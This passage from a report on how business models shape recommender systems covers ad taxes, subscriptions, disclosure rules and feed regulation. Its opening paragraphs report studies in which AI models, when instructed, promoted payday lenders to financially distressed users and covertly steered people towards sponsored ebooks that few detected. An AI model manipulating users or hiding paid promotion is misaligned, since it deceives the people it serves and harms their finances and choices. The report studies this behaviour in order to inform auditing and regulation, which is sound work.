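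A table wouldn't solve every problem. When instructed to promote payday lenders, the open models promoted them to users in financial distress in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. Maier and colleagues also found that small details of the method could change the results greatly. In their first attempt, the model that classified the answers ran out of space before finishing, and the rate of sponsored flights appeared to be only 4.7%.

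People often follow a biased assistant's recommendations. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an ebook to receive, using either an ordinary search engine or an AI assistant. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books to be sponsored. With search, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. With an assistant that promoted the sponsored books, 61.2% did. Labelling those books "Sponsored" made no significant difference, and when the researchers instructed the assistant to conceal the promotion, fewer than 10% of people detected it.

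In these experiments, the model that talks to the user also promotes the sponsor. OpenAI says this doesn't happen in ChatGPT's answers, so the results are more relevant to a company's own sales assistant, or to the Sponsored Agents that OpenAI began testing in September. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes these as business-sponsored agents that users can talk to after clicking an advertisement.

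OpenAI's claim that it keeps advertisements separate from ChatGPT's answers can also be partly tested. People on the free plan can turn advertisements off in exchange for lower message limits and fewer tools. An auditor could randomly switch accounts between the two settings, ask the same shopping questions in each, and count how often the answers recommend companies that advertise. A difference would contradict OpenAI's claim. If there were no difference, OpenAI might still have used advertising revenue to choose the model that serves both settings.

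Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the chance that a system recommends a product when a commercial intervention is present, minus the chance when it is absent. If an assistant recommends a brand of running shoe in 12% of answers with the intervention and 9% without it, the influence is three percentage points. An auditor can measure this when the intervention is a setting or an instruction. When revenue has affected how the model was trained, the auditor needs a version trained without that effect.

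### The ideal experiment

To isolate the effect of the revenue model, an experiment would need a separate version of the ranker for each model. A video service could randomly assign new users to a free plan with advertisements, a monthly subscription, or payment for each film. Every group would start with the same catalogue and an identical copy of the ranker. The company would then retrain each copy on its own group's behaviour and judge changes to it by the income from that group.

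People assigned to pay might leave, and those who stayed would be richer or keener on the service than the users who see advertisements. To reduce this problem, the company could give everyone $15 a month to spend on the service or keep. Subscribers would still have a real reason to consider cancelling, because they could keep the money.

To test whether the revenue model changes what a recommender promotes, a company would need perhaps five independently trained rankers for each revenue model, with equal budgets and equally long tests before launch. With only one ranker for each, the two could differ by chance or because one team of engineers had better ideas. Suppose series fill 62% of the first row under the advertising ranker and 58% under the subscription ranker. If two rankers trained for the same revenue model typically differ by five points, that four-point gap is weak evidence that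 the revenue model matters, even with a million users in each group.

Users' behaviour would differ between plans even with identical recommendations, because advertisements interrupt people and fees make them more selective. To separate these effects from the ranker's, the company could wait six months or a year, then give some subscribers a ranker trained for advertising and some users of the free plan a ranker trained for subscriptions. Comparing subscribers who have different rankers would show the ranker's effect, and comparing users who have the same ranker but different plans would show the effect of the advertisements and fees.

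The company could also have every ranker order the same videos for the same users, without showing anyone the results. This would need far fewer users than a test of renewals to show how the rankers differ in what they promote. Finding out whether people are better off would take longer and require surveys of satisfaction and regret as well as viewing records.

Few companies would run several worse-performing rankers for a year to answer this question. Outsiders could answer part of it cheaply by paying for subscriptions themselves. At €5.99 a month, buying Meta's ad-free plan for 500 randomly chosen volunteers for three months would cost about €9,000, plus recruitment costs. Another 500 would keep the advertisements, and a browser extension would record both groups' feeds. Assigning plans at random would remove the bias that arises when people choose their own, but the experiment couldn't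 show how advertising had shaped a ranker that both groups shared.

Neither version would measure how creators respond. If half of a video site's users see advertisements and half subscribe, each creator still makes one set of videos for both. To measure their response, a company would have to assign revenue models to whole countries or language markets with mostly separate creators, and wait long enough for the creators to change what they make.

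## Can a change of business model be used to change what recommenders pursue?

Governments and companies are unlikely to wait for experiments as demanding as those in the last section. Several governments already tax online advertising or restrict its targeting, and many companies have added subscriptions. The merits of each option depend on who can bring it about, whether it would change the recommender's objective, and what users and firms would lose.

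### How advertising can harm people who never see it

*Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) makes a detailed economic case for moving platforms from advertising to subscriptions. In its model, a platform offers entertainment and a single firm sells a product that suits some users but not others. An advertisement makes the product look either promising or unpromising to each viewer. The product is more likely to look promising to people it suits, but it also looks promising to some people it doesn't suit. Sophisticated users know how often this happens, while naive users underestimate it, partly because they don't realise how closely advertisers tailor what they see.

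The platform first sets any subscription fee and offers the firm a contract that specifies the ad load and a payment. The firm then chooses its price, users decide whether to join, and finally they decide how much of the product to buy. Everyone who joins spends the same total time on the platform, so each advertisement replaces some entertainment.

In an example with invented numbers, the product suits half of all users. It looks promising to 60% of the people it suits and to 40% of those it doesn't, but naive users think the second figure is 20%. After a promising impression, a user works out the chance that the product is suitable like this:

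chance it suits = (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × believed rate of false promise)

After a promising impression, sophisticated users' belief is 60% and naive users' is 75%. After an unpromising impression, sophisticated users' belief is 40% and naive users' is 33%. Half of viewers get each impression, so sophisticated users' beliefs still average the correct 50%, while the average for naive users rises to 54%.

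Suppose the number of units each person buys is 24 times the believed chance, minus the price in dollars. Each unit costs $2 to make, half of users are naive, and nearly all the naive users see the advertisement.

| | No advertisements | Advertisements for naive users |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the product | $7.00 | $7.25 |
| Firm's average profit per user, before paying the platform | $25.00 | $27.56 |
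| Sophisticated user's gain from the product | $12.50 | $11.28 |
| Naive user's gain from the product | $12.50 | $10.28 |

The firm would pay nothing to reach sophisticated users, because advertising doesn't change how much they buy on average. Advertising makes naive users buy more, so the firm raises its price for everyone, and the platform collects the extra $2.56 as advertising revenue. Sophisticated users lose $1.22 even if they see no advertisements. Naive users lose the same amount through the higher price and another $1 through worse purchases. They expected the advertisements to improve their purchases by $12, so they also tolerate a lot of them. The platform raises the ad load to the most that naive users will accept, which is more than sophisticated users will.

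In the model, subscriptions do better than advertising only because they do no harm. The fee equals the full value of the entertainment, so users are exactly as well off as they would be without the platform. Advertising leaves both groups worse off than they would be with no platform.

### Why offering both plans makes it worse

A platform that can use only one revenue model gives up sophisticated users' fees if it chooses advertising. In the example, advertising earns an average of $2.56 per user, so if the subscription fee is $4, the platform chooses subscriptions. If it can offer both plans, it can charge the sophisticated half $4 and show advertising to the naive half. Averaged over all users, that earns $2 from subscriptions and $2.56 from advertising, or $4.56 in total, so the platform introduces advertising. The same switch happens at any fee between $2.56 and about $5.13.

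The second plan removes the protection that sophisticated users had been giving naive ones. Such pairs of plans are now common. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a figure that, in 2025, 46% of subscriptions to streaming services with both kinds of plan were to the one with advertisements.

Competition doesn't reliably solve the problem. Two firms selling identical products would normally undercut each other until neither made a profit. Advertising gives people different impressions of them, so both firms can charge more. Competing platforms drive each other's subscription fees to zero, which leaves advertising as their only source of profit.

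### What the result depends on

The harm comes from naive users' excessive optimism. If everyone understood the advertisements, the platform would choose subscriptions and nobody would be worse off. In a version of the model where people become sophisticated after a disappointing purchase, heavy advertising is less profitable because it leaves fewer naive users. The harm to sophisticated users also depends on the firm charging everyone the same price. If it could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly, sophisticated users would gain from lower prices, while naive users would lose even more.

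The claim that advertising to sophisticated users earns nothing depends on the model's simple form of demand. With other forms, advertising to them could also be profitable, though naive users would still bring in extra revenue.

Acemoglu and colleagues also discuss a nine-year experiment on Facebook, which found that the typical user's dislike of advertisements amounted to less than 10% of what they gained from the service. They infer that advertising does most of its harm in other ways, such as by raising prices. The experiment can't confirm that, because higher prices affect both people who see advertisements and people who don't.

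The model's biggest limitation for understanding recommenders is that the platform chooses only how many advertisements to show and what to charge, not which videos to show. The harm comes from advertisements that mislead buyers, and it would be the same even if the feed were perfectly ordered. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that advertising also encourages more addictive or provocative content, but they leave that question to later research.

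### What an advertising tax would do

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a high enough flat tax on advertising revenue improves welfare, because it makes subscriptions relatively more profitable. In the example with a $4 fee, the platform returns to subscriptions for everyone once the tax exceeds 22%. A 10% tax would have that effect only if the fee were above about $4.61.

They also design a more precise scheme, which taxes only the ad load above a chosen level and subsidises both the product and free access to the platform. Even this falls short of the ideal, because a planner would like to show naive users fewer advertisements than sophisticated ones, but naive users offered two plans would pick the one with more.

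A flat tax on advertising revenue does not change the order of a feed on a platform funded only by advertising, because it reduces every item's value by the same proportion. On a plan with both fees and advertisements, the tax shifts some weight towards renewals, but in the earlier example of four items it would have to exceed 60% before the short clips fell from third place to last.

A tax on advertising revenue could also weaken moderation. In Madio and Quinn's model, described earlier, platforms remove content partly to keep advertisers. Suppose a platform spends $95 on moderation that protects $100 of advertising revenue. A 10% tax would leave only $90 of that revenue, which is less than the moderation costs.

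### The taxes that exist

Existing digital services taxes are far below 22%. EMARKETER's *Meta passes ‘location fees’ onto businesses, raising ad costs across Europe* lists rates of 5% in Austria and Turkey, 3% in France, Italy and Spain, and 2% in the UK. Meta paid these taxes itself until 1 July 2026, when it began adding them to advertisers' bills under a plan described in Bloomberg's *Meta Hikes Fees for Advertisers to Cover Europe’s Digital Taxes* (2026). Google's *Country-specific fees in Display & Video 360* shows that Google has charged advertisers an extra 5% in Austria since July 2023.

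Shoppers seem to pay much of the cost of the tax. *Navigating the Amazon*, by Langenmayr and Muddasani, found that in most countries Amazon raised its fees by roughly the amount of the tax, and that sellers passed most of the increase on to consumers. A platform that passes on a tax can still lose some revenue, since an advertiser with a fixed budget of €105 can then buy only €100 of advertising. But a loss of about 5% gives the platform little reason to rebuild its business around subscriptions.

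PPC Land's *86% of Austria's digital ad euros now leave the country* reports that 98% of the revenue from Austria's digital advertising tax comes from large international platforms, the companies that critics of advertising have in mind. The 65 companies that owed the tax in 2025 took in €2.74 billion, or 85% of the country's digital advertising market. But the tax doesn't put online advertising at much of a disadvantage, because Austria has taxed television, radio, poster and print advertising since 2000, according to the Austrian Ministry of Finance's *Digital Tax Act 2020*.

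American states have had trouble keeping such taxes in force. Maryland's, passed in 2021, took 2.5% to 10% of digital advertising revenue from companies with global revenue of at least $100 million. In *Peacock TV, LLC v. Comptroller of Maryland* (2026), decided on 14 August 2026, the Maryland Tax Court ordered the state to refund what a streaming service had paid. TaxProf Blog's *Maryland Digital Ad Tax Rulings Shift Debate to What Comes Next* (2026) lists free speech and the federal Internet Tax Freedom Act among the grounds. That act forbids states to tax online commerce while leaving similar offline commerce untaxed, and Maryland has no statewide tax on billboard or newspaper advertising. The state has appealed, as MediaPost's *Maryland Seeks To Reinstate Digital Ad Tax* (2026) reports. If the ruling stands, states may have to tax billboards to tax ads in feeds, which would make the tax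 a clumsy way to change recommenders.

Utah has tried to reduce this risk by taxing "targeted" advertising instead of digital advertising, according to MultiState (2026). Illinois also taxes "targeted" advertising, but its law is openly meant to tax digital transactions and is much closer to Maryland's, so many of the same legal arguments apply to it. Starting in January 2027, the Illinois tax takes 10% of receipts (PwC's *Illinois legislature passes budget bill with new digital taxes*, 2026). NetChoice, a technology trade group, has already sued to stop it (MediaPost's *NetChoice Sues To Strike Down Illinois Taxes On Targeted Ads, Social Platforms*, 2026).

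Illinois will also charge social media platforms between 10 and 50 cents a month for each user. Chicago introduced a similar charge earlier, at 50 cents for each user after the first 100,000 (Capitol Fax's *Big Tech sues over Chicago social media tax* (2026)). A charge per user gives a platform no reason to shorten anyone's visits. At the 93 cents an hour that EMARKETER forecast for Facebook and Instagram, a user brings in enough to cover a 50-cent monthly charge in about 32 minutes. Anyone who spends less time than that in a month loses the platform money, so it has a reason to get them to stay longer.

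These governments mostly want revenue. Maryland planned to spend the money on schools (Bramwell, 2026, *Maryland Fight for Digital Ad Tax is Not Over—Yet*), and Illinois expects more than $800 million from a package that includes its new advertising and social media charges (Bloomberg, *Illinois Governor Approves Taxes on Digital Ads, Social Media*). A tax that drove platforms away from advertising would raise nothing, so a government that depends on the income has a reason to keep the rate low.

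### Can there be too many subscriptions?

*Digital Business Models and Quality Investment* (Allain, Bourreau and Darlas, 2025), a working paper from the French research centre CREST, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It models two competing platforms that each choose whether to charge users or show advertisements, and then decide how much to invest in quality. In the model, people can join one platform or both, and advertisements annoy them but don't mislead them.

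The platforms' choice depends on a ratio:

return to ads = value to the advertiser of reaching one user ÷ annoyance to that user

If an advertisement is worth 3 cents to the advertiser and causes 2 cents' worth of annoyance, its return is 1.5. When the return is below 1, both platforms charge users, which is also best for users. When it is slightly above 1, both still charge, although users would be better off if at least one carried advertisements. Users can't see how many advertisements a platform shows before they join, so they correctly expect a platform with advertisements to show too many. This makes advertising less profitable than it would be if the platform could commit to showing fewer. At higher returns, at least one platform carries advertisements.

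Either revenue model can produce better quality. A platform that charges users invests more in quality than one funded by advertisements if the service is worth more to an undecided user than that user's attention is worth to advertisers, and less if the attention is worth more.

The two models disagree mainly because only Acemoglu and colleagues assume that advertising misleads people. If it does, there is too much of it, but if it only annoys them, there may be too little. A regulator would need to know which is closer to the truth before pushing platforms towards subscriptions. "Quality" in the CREST model is anything users value, so the model doesn't show whether a platform would rank by time, clicks or satisfaction.

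### Who would pay, and who would be left out

In both models, everyone can afford the fee. In practice, someone who spends 20 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram would bring in $18.60 in advertising revenue at EMARKETER's rate, so a subscription that fully replaced it would cost about that much. Many people couldn't or wouldn't pay it. Those who did would also lose out, because a social network is less useful when friends and relatives have left.

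An optional subscription avoids this, but few people may take it up. YouTube sold an ad-free version in 2020, yet it got about 85% of its revenue from advertising that year, according to a figure that Acemoglu and colleagues cite. If most users stay on the free plan and the company trains one ranker for everybody, the ranker will keep serving the advertising business. Meta's ad-free offer in Europe has the same weakness.

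Even a complete switch might not change the objective much. Netflix and Spotify have struggled to turn renewals into something a recommender can learn from, and a subscription service that ranks by hours watched will promote much the same things as an advertising platform. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* is more hopeful. It finds the most promising innovation in feeds on platforms that don't depend on conventional advertising, and gives LinkedIn and the dating app Hinge as examples of services whose paying users want something definite, such as a better job. But both services also sell advertising, and in the models of matchmaking described earlier, a dating app has reasons to delay the success its users are paying for.

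### Limits on targeted advertising

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, bans ads targeted at minors through profiling, and ads targeted at anyone through profiles that use sensitive data such as religion or health. Such limits address one cause of the harm in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, which is that naive users don't realize how closely advertisers have targeted them.

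The effect on ranking is harder to predict. If a limit cuts the revenue from every hour of viewing equally, the order stays the same. But advertisers who can't target a keen photographer across the site may pay more to appear beside videos about cameras. If the film about a product in the four-item example now earns $1 an hour from advertising and everything else earns 10 cents, the film is worth 25 cents per showing and the clips 10 cents, so the film moves from last place to first. In that case, the limit would improve privacy but make feeds more commercial.

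Less profitable advertising has other side effects. In the CREST model, stronger privacy protection can lead platforms to charge users, which may leave users better or worse off. In the model of exposure and cash discussed earlier, recommendations also become less accurate when advertising earns less.

### Disclosing paid promotion

Disclosure costs firms little, and regulators can require it without deciding how firms should rank items. European consumer law already requires online shops and booking sites to say when a seller has paid for a higher place in search results. This rule covers a hotel that pays extra commission to move up a list. It fits Spotify's Discovery Mode less well, because listeners haven't searched for anything when the app chooses their next song, and labels accept a lower royalty in exchange for promotion instead of paying Spotify directly.

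A label for each song could say that Spotify earns more when it plays, but this probably wouldn't change the recommendations. In Bourreau and Gaudin's model, subscribers know about the bias and pay a lower fee because of it, but the service's objective stays the same and it still steers them. In the experiments with AI shopping assistants, labelling books as sponsored made no significant difference to how many people chose them.

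Disclosure may work better if it teaches people something they can use next time. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that tools which help naive users learn how targeting works would make heavy advertising less profitable. A list of the songs a service promoted at a discount last month might work better than a small label that listeners stop noticing.

### Public and non-profit funding

At public broadcasters, where neither advertisers nor subscribers decide the budget, recommenders can pursue goals such as diversity. The BBC gets most of its income from a licence fee, and Germany's ZDF from a charge on households. In its published principles for machine learning, the BBC commits to systems that reflect its values, including diversity and quality. ZDF has published explanations of its recommendation algorithms and the metrics it uses to judge them, which include diversity as well as accuracy.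 It has also adjusted its recommendations to give less popular programmes more of a chance of being recommended.

A publicly funded broadcaster can afford such choices, but it won't necessarily make them. It also has a reason to count viewing, because it will struggle to defend its funding if nobody watches. Suppose its model gives a comedy a score of 0.5 and a documentary 0.4. A bonus of 0.15 for subjects the viewer hasn't tried would put the documentary first. The broadcaster would lose no advertising revenue, but somebody has to choose the bonus, and a government that controls the budget may take an interest in which programmes receive it.

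Only a legislature can create this kind of funding on a large scale, and households pay whether or not they use the service. Smaller non-profit platforms are easier to start. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes one called Sparkable, which promotes posts rated highly by users who have disagreed on other subjects. A company also seems able to try a new objective without becoming a non-profit. In 2023, the commercial video site Dailymotion announced a feed that adds videos with a different opinion on subjects the user enjoys.

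### Acting on the ranking itself

Changing the ranking directly avoids having to guess how a new source of income would affect it.

| Lever | Who can use it | What changes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feed without profiling | Legislators, then each user | The ranker stops using the user's profile | The result may be worse to use |
| Limits on feeds for minors | Legislators and courts | Personalised ranking is off by default | Platforms must find out users' ages |
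| Ranking by surveys | Platforms | Predicted answers join the ranking score | Few people answer |
| New payout rules | Platforms | Creators supply different items | Creators exploit the new rule |

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Platforms can comply without changing their main feed, so the effect depends on how many people choose the alternative and whether the app remembers their choice.

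The alternative is often a chronological feed. The Knight-Georgetown Institute cites research showing that such feeds can expose people to more harmful content and encourage accounts to post constantly, since the newest post always comes first. People who try a chronological feed may also switch back. Chronological order makes little sense for Netflix or Spotify, where users seldom want the newest item. A list of popular or editor-chosen titles would also comply with the law, but it would favour whatever is already popular or whatever the service wants to promote.

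**Limits on addictive feeds** apply to people who are less able to choose for themselves. New York passed a law in 2024 that bars platforms from giving minors feeds based on their personal data unless a parent agrees. Meta's settlement with the American states, reached after a jury found the company negligent in an earlier case, instead limits how long teenagers can use the service. The ban on personalisation removes one tool for holding a teenager's attention, and the time limit reduces the reward for holding it beyond that limit, but neither sets a different goal for the platform.

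Surveys give the ranking system another target. YouTube and Meta have used predicted survey answers in ranking while still earning their money from advertising. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says the practice is far from common because surveys are hard to write well and frequent questions annoy people. Pinterest uses surveys to check new models before launch, asking about qualities such as inspiration and relevance. Hinge asks users how their dates went, and their answers show what they want better than a record of their swipes does.

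A platform can survey its users and still reject every change that reduces its revenue, so its rule for accepting changes matters as much as how it scores recommendations. A regulator could ask platforms to publish how much revenue they are willing to lose from a change, or to report how the changes they rejected affected users' ratings.

**Payout rules** affect the feed more slowly because they work by changing what creators make. When Kindle Unlimited switched to paying authors by pages read, it stopped rewarding them for splitting novels into parts but encouraged padding. X paid creators for views while its ranking system still rewarded replies. A company that wants different content therefore has to change the ranking and the payments together.

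Regulators who want to know whether any of these measures has worked will need long experiments. The Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends keeping some users on an unchanged version for a year or more, and reports that most platforms run such comparisons for no longer than a business quarter. It also warns that companies tend to overestimate their successes. When a team tests fifty changes and launches the one with the best result, that result is usually due in part to luck. Teams can correct for this by choosing the winner with one part of the data and measuring its effect with another.

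Small platforms would find this hardest. By the estimate given earlier, detecting a half-point change in renewals takes about 30,000 users in each group. A service with 100,000 users would have to put more than half of them in a single experiment, while a company the size of Meta could run it on a tiny fraction of its audience.
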